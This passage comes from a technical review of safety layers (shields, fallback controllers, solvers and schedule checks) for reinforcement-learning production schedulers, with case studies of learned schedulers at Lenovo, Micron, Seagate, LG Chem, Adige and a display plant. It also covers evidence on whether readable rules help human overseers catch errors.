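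*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) concludes that shielding needs to scale better to larger models, and it speeds up the calculation by dividing the model into parts. Continuous quantities are also difficult because the software usually has to divide them into a grid. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) explains that the shield blocks many safe actions if the grid fits the plant's behaviour badly, and it changes the coordinates to improve the fit.

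Some shields only limit the probability of harm. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, calculate their shield from sampled transitions, which provides strong statistical evidence of safety but no proof. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that calculates the risk of every action and blocks those above a threshold. In a grid world where the agent can slip into lava, thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 still allowed a few violations during training. The agent without a shield also learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava.

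A low risk limit for each decision can still allow a large risk over a whole schedule. If each of 400 decisions carried an independent 0.001 risk of an accident, the chance of at least one accident would be about 33%. A factory should therefore set the limit for a whole shift or year and derive the limit for each decision from it.

Shields don't necessarily make a policy perform worse. In experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones. Brorholt and colleagues found that a shield works better when it is present during training than when engineers add it afterwards. This is plausible, since a policy trained without a shield may come to rely on actions that the shield later blocks.

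### A conventional controller that takes over

Engineers can also let the neural policy run until the plant approaches a limit, then switch to a conventional controller. The switch has to happen while the conventional controller can still keep the plant within that limit.

We can calculate that point for the reactor. Full cooling can bring the temperature down only if *x* is below 20. Suppose a monitor checks the temperature every minute and switches to full cooling when *x* reaches 16. If *x* is just below 16 at one check, the neural policy can raise it to at most 17.6 + 2 = 19.6 by the next, by heating at the maximum rate. Full cooling then lowers it slowly. The reactor therefore can't run away at the hot end, however badly the network behaves, and proving this doesn't require analysing the network. If the monitor switched at 17 instead, *x* could reach 20.7, where full cooling can no longer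 bring the temperature down.

This proof again depends on the plant model, as well as the thermometer, the valve and the switch. If the policy and the monitor run on the same computer, one crash could disable both. A mask inside the policy's own program has the same weakness. It prevents bad choices only while the software works, so it is not an independent safeguard. The functional safety standards offer a more familiar option, which is a conventional safety function on separate equipment.

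### Solvers and the finished schedule

For schedules, a solver can complete or repair a network's output. *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* describes a system by Kotary and colleagues in which a network predicts when each operation should start. The system takes the order of jobs on each machine from these predictions, and an exact method then calculates start times that satisfy the constraints. If the predicted orders contradict one another, a simple greedy procedure is meant to take over, but it was never needed in the tests.

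The solver's guarantee covers only the choices the network has left open. In the two-job shop, if the network schedules job B first on machine 1, the solver can prove that 11 hours is the best remaining makespan. The true optimum is 10 hours, but the solver can no longer reach it.

The review groups such controls under four headings. Three concern the evidence for releasing a schedule, and the fourth, recovery, covers what happens when a check fails or the deadline passes.

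| Heading | Question | Possible control in a factory |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Does the schedule satisfy the stated constraints? | Mask, solver, or a check of the finished schedule |
| Performance | How good or how risky is it under stated conditions? | Lower bound on the makespan, or simulation |
| Applicability | Does the evidence cover today's orders and conditions? | Comparison with the tested range, and monitoring |
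| Recovery | What happens if a check fails or time runs out? | Dispatching rule, solver or planner |

The headings are useful because success under one is weak evidence of success under the others. In the two-job shop, the longest job takes 9 hours, so no schedule can be shorter. An 11-hour schedule is at most 22% longer than the optimum, whatever the optimum is. But this bound doesn't show that a batch stays within its waiting limit or that the processing times are still correct. Recovery also has to be fast enough. If a failed schedule must be replaced within five minutes, a solver that needs an hour is too slow, but a dispatching rule is probably fast enough.

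The review found no direct evidence in the representative cases it examined that separate software checked the finished schedule. The schedules were feasible because of how the systems built them or because a solver completed them. One factory reported automatic validation but gave too little detail to classify it. The cases were chosen deliberately, so they don't show how common such checks are in industry.

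For a 20 × 20 schedule, the missing check would take a fraction of a second. A program would confirm that each operation starts after the previous one in its job has finished (380 comparisons) and after the previous one on its machine has finished (another 380). It would then compare every batch's wait with its limit. The check works for a schedule from any source, but it should have its own code and take its limits directly from the process records, because otherwise it could repeat the scheduler's mistakes. A shop that chooses jobs one at a time has no finished schedule to check in advance, so the program would have to check each planned move and its foreseeable consequences.

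### Constraints that nobody wrote down

The main objection to safety layers is that they enforce only the constraints they are given; in the words of the review, masks and similar controls "cover only what they encode". Suppose residue from product P reacts with product Q, but nobody recorded this because planners always ran a cleaning batch between the two out of habit. A neural policy trained to save time might schedule Q directly after P. The mask would allow it, the shield's model would show no danger, and the finished schedule would pass every check.

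Defenders of safety layers can reply that proofs, tests and readable rules have the same gap. A planner who didn't already know about the reaction could read a formula that puts Q after P and notice nothing. Someone who knows about it can write a constraint that applies to every future policy, including networks that nobody can read. A list of constraints is also usually much shorter than a policy, so specialists can review it line by line.

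The reply is strong but incomplete. Reading a policy can prompt new questions. For example, an engineer who sees that a formula ignores the previous product might ask whether that matters. Optimisation also makes gaps in the list more dangerous. Planners working by habit may stay far from a limit, while a policy rewarded for a short makespan will use every minute the constraints permit. If the true safe wait is 110 minutes but the recorded limit is 120, the old schedules may never have revealed the error, but the new policy could exceed the safe wait every day.

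Factories can reduce this risk by comparing each schedule the policy produces with past schedules before using it. A specialist should review any sequences, waits or temperatures that the plant has never tried, even if they break no written rule. This comparison works whether the policy is a neural network or a formula, and it uses the planners' experience without requiring them to understand the policy.

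## Use in real plants and tests with the people who run them

Several companies already schedule production with learned policies, so opacity does not always prevent adoption. It could still explain why so few plants use them.

### Two reviews that seem to disagree

Mayerhoff and Schmidt (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for autonomous production planning and control*, reviewed 196 papers published from 2018 to 2024 and sorted them by how close each came to a working factory.

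| Level | Where the researchers tested the policy | Share of studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simulation with synthetic data | about 87% |
| 2 | Simulation with real industrial data | about 10% |
| 3 | Simulation and a physical test rig | about 3% |
| 4 | Live production, under sustained autonomous control | none |

Yet *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* lists four cases of learned scheduling in routine operation, at a Lenovo laptop factory, an AMOLED display plant, an LG Chem petrochemical plant and Micron's chip plants. The papers on all four appeared by 2024, so publication dates don't explain the disagreement.

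Much of the difference comes from definitions. Level 4 requires a policy to control live production by itself, continuously and over a long period. The top level in *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* requires only documented routine use, even if a person approves every schedule. Staff at Lenovo and LG Chem have the final say over the schedule, so neither case would reach Level 4.

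The other two are harder to explain this way. In the display plant, software released the decisions automatically, and the system ran for a year. The paper on Micron describes a later version of the company's system as autonomous but doesn't say how long that version has run. Mayerhoff and Schmidt acknowledge that their search terms and databases may have missed relevant papers. Their result is good evidence that autonomous scheduling is rare in published research, but not that it is absent from factories.

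### Who can overrule the schedule

The table also includes a Seagate plant whose scheduler does not use reinforcement learning. *Fab-Wide Scheduling of Semiconductor Plants* (Konstantelos, Wiebe and colleagues, 2022) describes it in detail.

| Plant | What forms the schedule | Who can reject or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Lenovo, laptops | Neural policy | Planners, who review the schedule and can edit it |
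| Display plant, photolithography | Learned policy or a conventional rule | Software that picks between the two; the paper names no person |
| LG Chem, naphtha cracking | Learned policies, a simulator and a search | Plant staff, who choose among the proposed schedules |
| Micron, chips | Learned policy | Engineers at first; automatic release later |
| Seagate, disk-drive recording heads | Simulation and mathematical optimisation | Managers, who limit which machines it guides and how strongly |

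Lenovo's system schedules orders on 43 assembly lines, according to *Lenovo Schedules Laptop Manufacturing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A mask blocks choices that would break operating constraints. Planners set the priorities, review the schedule and lock any changes they make. The system then reschedules the remaining work. Planners can therefore overrule a choice without knowing why the policy made it.

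The paper reports that scheduling time fell from six hours to 30 minutes, the backlog fell by 20% and order fulfilment improved by 23%. Lenovo's *Smart Production Planning System recognized as finalist* gives a scheduling time of 90 seconds and a 20% improvement in fulfilment. The 90 seconds may cover only the calculation. The reported improvements are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes could have contributed. The paper also credits the system with $2.69 billion in extra revenue in 2020, but the pandemic raised demand for laptops that year.

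In the display plant, a learned policy and a conventional rule each propose a decision. A filter removes unavailable actions, and a fixed formula picks the proposal with the better performance figures. This limits the damage from a bad learned choice without requiring anyone to understand the choice, but only if the formula measures whatever makes it bad. The published comparison covers four months at about 480 decisions a day.

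LG Chem's plant is the closest of the four to the chemical examples in earlier sections, because naphtha crackers process flammable hydrocarbons at high temperatures. Staff enter the operating data, inspect the candidate schedules and download the one they want. The published figures on profit and constraints come from a simulator, so they don't show how well the chosen schedules worked in the plant.

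Micron removed human approval in stages. The policy first made recommendations in the background, and engineers then decided each shift whether to follow them. Automatic release came later, with monitoring and set conditions for retraining.

*Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* describes filters, automatic selection, human approval and monitoring at these four plants, but mentions nobody who had to read the policy. This is good evidence that a company can adopt a learned scheduler without reading its policy. It doesn't show how often opacity prevents adoption, because a company that rejected a neural scheduler for that reason probably wouldn't publish a paper about it. Most of the decisions also risked commercial problems, such as late orders, rather than harm to people.

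### Seagate's gradual rollout

The scheduler introduced at the Seagate plant was not a black box, and Konstantelos and colleagues call all its decisions "fully explainable". It simulates the whole plant, predicts where queues will form and changes the priority of individual wafers. For example, it holds back a wafer whose next machine is down for maintenance so that others can go first.

Seagate still introduced the software cautiously. Managers could limit it to selected groups of machines and small changes in priority, then give it more control as operators checked its decisions. The trial ran from March to May 2022, and by June the software was working around the clock. Maps of predicted queues helped the team justify its decisions but did not replace the trial.

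The benefits are hard to measure because there was no comparable plant without the system. In simulations over 12-hour periods, priority-weighted average cycle time was 1.15% shorter than with a set of conventional dispatching rules. During the trial, staff needed fewer temporary rules to control the flow of wafers, and by the final weeks they were switching them on or off fewer than 150 times a week, well below the level before the trial. Five of the paper's seven authors worked for Flexciton, the supplier, and the other two for Seagate.

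Steele, Elaoud and colleagues (2024) write in *Deployment of a Novel Production Planning and Prescriptive Analytics Solution* that Seagate aims to make decisions autonomous at every level, partly because workers are scarce. A plant with that aim can't rely indefinitely on planners to approve every schedule.

### Learned control of a chemical process

Both reviews cover scheduling and production planning, so the distillation column in Yokkaichi described in the first section is outside their scope. It would otherwise come close to Level 4, because a learned policy has controlled it directly for several years.

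While operators still entered the policy's recommendations by hand, they could compare each one with what they would have done and refuse any that looked wrong. They did not need to interpret the policy to do this, which would have been difficult with a kernel method. Experience with the column therefore suggests that supervised use can persuade operators to accept a policy they cannot interpret. But the policy sets only two valves, and its stated purpose is steady, efficient operation, not emergency protection.

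Much less evidence exists for policies that control a production line directly. *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* describes an experiment on a welding line for water heaters, in which a learned policy sent commands to the line's controllers. One run lasted about 13 minutes and included 23 requests. It showed that the connection worked, but it was too short to show how the policy would cope with a month of breakdowns and rush orders.

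### Planners who asked for reasons

The best evidence that opacity can stop adoption comes from Adige, an Italian manufacturer of laser-cutting and tube-bending machines. Genetti, Scarton and colleagues (2025) worked with the company's planners, operations director and chief information officer for six months for *An intelligent Digital Twin based on machine learning for interpretable decision-making*.

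In the first round, the researchers tried several scheduling methods, including a neural policy trained with PPO, a genetic algorithm and a simple heuristic. The results were promising in simulation, but staff were reluctant to use a system whose workings they couldn't see. Planners and the operations director often said things like "I'd like to know why the system proposes". The complaint applies to genetic algorithms as well as neural networks, because they too can return a schedule without a reason that planners would recognise.

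For the second round, the researchers evolved decision trees. A tree gives each order a priority from 1 to 10, based on the machine type, the arrival dates of two components, the delivery date and the number of orders left. A separate program then starts orders by priority as space and workers become available. The tree is readable, but it doesn't fully determine the sequence, because the program chooses randomly among orders with the same priority.

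Users also helped steer the search. Every ten generations, they saw the two best trees and voted for the one they preferred, which made that tree more likely to be a parent of the next generation. With the votes, the search needed up to 21% fewer simulations to reach the same makespan. The saving was statistically significant on two of five data sets. On the real data set, which contained 345 orders, the p-value was 0.069, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. Each comparison used ten runs.

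Four language models described the finished trees in plain English. Genetti and colleagues present these descriptions as clear and concise, but not all are reliable. Microsoft's Phi-3 described one tree as if the delivery dates had passed, although the tree prioritizes orders the factory has yet to build. A planner could notice this error by checking the description against the tree, which is harder to do with a written explanation of a neural network.

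The paper says that Adige successfully implemented the solution, but that preliminary tests were still under way and it was too early for figures on the plant's performance. The Adige case is good evidence that planners may resist a scheduler they don't understand, but much weaker evidence that a readable one improves their decisions.

### Whether readable rules help people catch errors

The results from Adige measure makespan and search speed, not whether planners noticed bad recommendations. Measuring that requires an experiment in which the system sometimes makes mistakes and researchers count how many of those mistakes people correct.

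*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports such experiments outside manufacturing, with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw how the model calculated its prediction, while others saw only the result. People who saw a simple calculation predicted the model's output better, but they did not follow its advice more closely. Those who saw the calculation were also worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

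Planners know their own shop far better than most people know apartment prices, so they might do better. But a schedule is much more complicated than one price, which could make the overload worse. The result still undermines the assumption that people who can read a rule will supervise it well.

Factories could collect better evidence from their own records. Whenever a planner at a plant like Lenovo's edits a schedule, engineers could simulate the original and edited versions under the breakdowns and delays that actually occurred. Engineers would also need to check a sample of unedited schedules, because planners who improve 60 of the 100 schedules they edit might still leave 200 bad ones unchanged. They would need to compare planners who have explanations with planners who don't, too. None of the four plants with learned schedulers has published complete records of how often staff intervened.

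### Obstacles that a readable policy would not remove

Mayerhoff and Schmidt consider the training environment, usually a simulator, the main bottleneck. If it leaves out delays, missing data and sensor noise, a policy can score well by exploiting conditions that don't exist in the plant. Adding detail slows the simulator. Learning to Dispatch originally trained on 40,000 simulated schedules for each problem size. At one second each, these would take about 11 hours on one processor. If a detailed factory model needed five minutes per schedule, they would take about 139 days.

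Opacity also gets little attention in the papers Mayerhoff and Schmidt reviewed. Their summary of future research needs cites five papers on explaining a policy's decisions and 14 that call for environments with machine breakdowns or similar disruptions. These counts are only a rough guide to what holds factories back, because researchers wrote the papers and plant managers may have other priorities.

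Getting usable data is also a problem because order systems, production software and machine controllers often record the same event in different ways, and company boundaries or security rules can block access. Adige changed its business software in 2021 and could not transfer all its old records, so the researchers had to start with synthetic orders.

A good schedule is of little use if it arrives late or operators don't follow it. Seagate's plant sends new data every five minutes, but a plant-wide calculation takes about seven, so the machines sometimes work from slightly outdated priorities. Adamson, Weinstock and colleagues, who worked on a Renesas chip plant, name infrequent updates and low adherence to schedules as limits on advanced scheduling systems. Operators may ignore a schedule because they distrust it, in which case explanations might help, or because it no longer matches the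 work in front of them.

A conventional solver is sometimes good enough. Samsonov, Behery and Lakemeyer trained a policy to schedule foil extrusion a week at a time and compared it with two solvers on 2,000 small problems. The solvers' schedules were between about 1% and 10% closer to the optimum. For 15 orders on three machines, the policy took less than 2.3 minutes and the solvers almost an hour. A factory that plans once a week can usually wait an hour for a better schedule, but the policy's speed matters more after a breakdown.

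Replacing the network with a formula or tree would not solve most of these problems. A formula evolved in an inaccurate simulator can also exploit the simulator's errors, and it needs the same data and connections to the plant as a network. Readability could help more with safety assurance, which Mayerhoff and Schmidt also list as an obstacle. They want evidence that a policy respects its constraints and behaves predictably when sensors are noisy or rare events occur. An engineer might find a missing temperature limit by reading a short rule, although a mask or a shield could also enforce that limit on a network.
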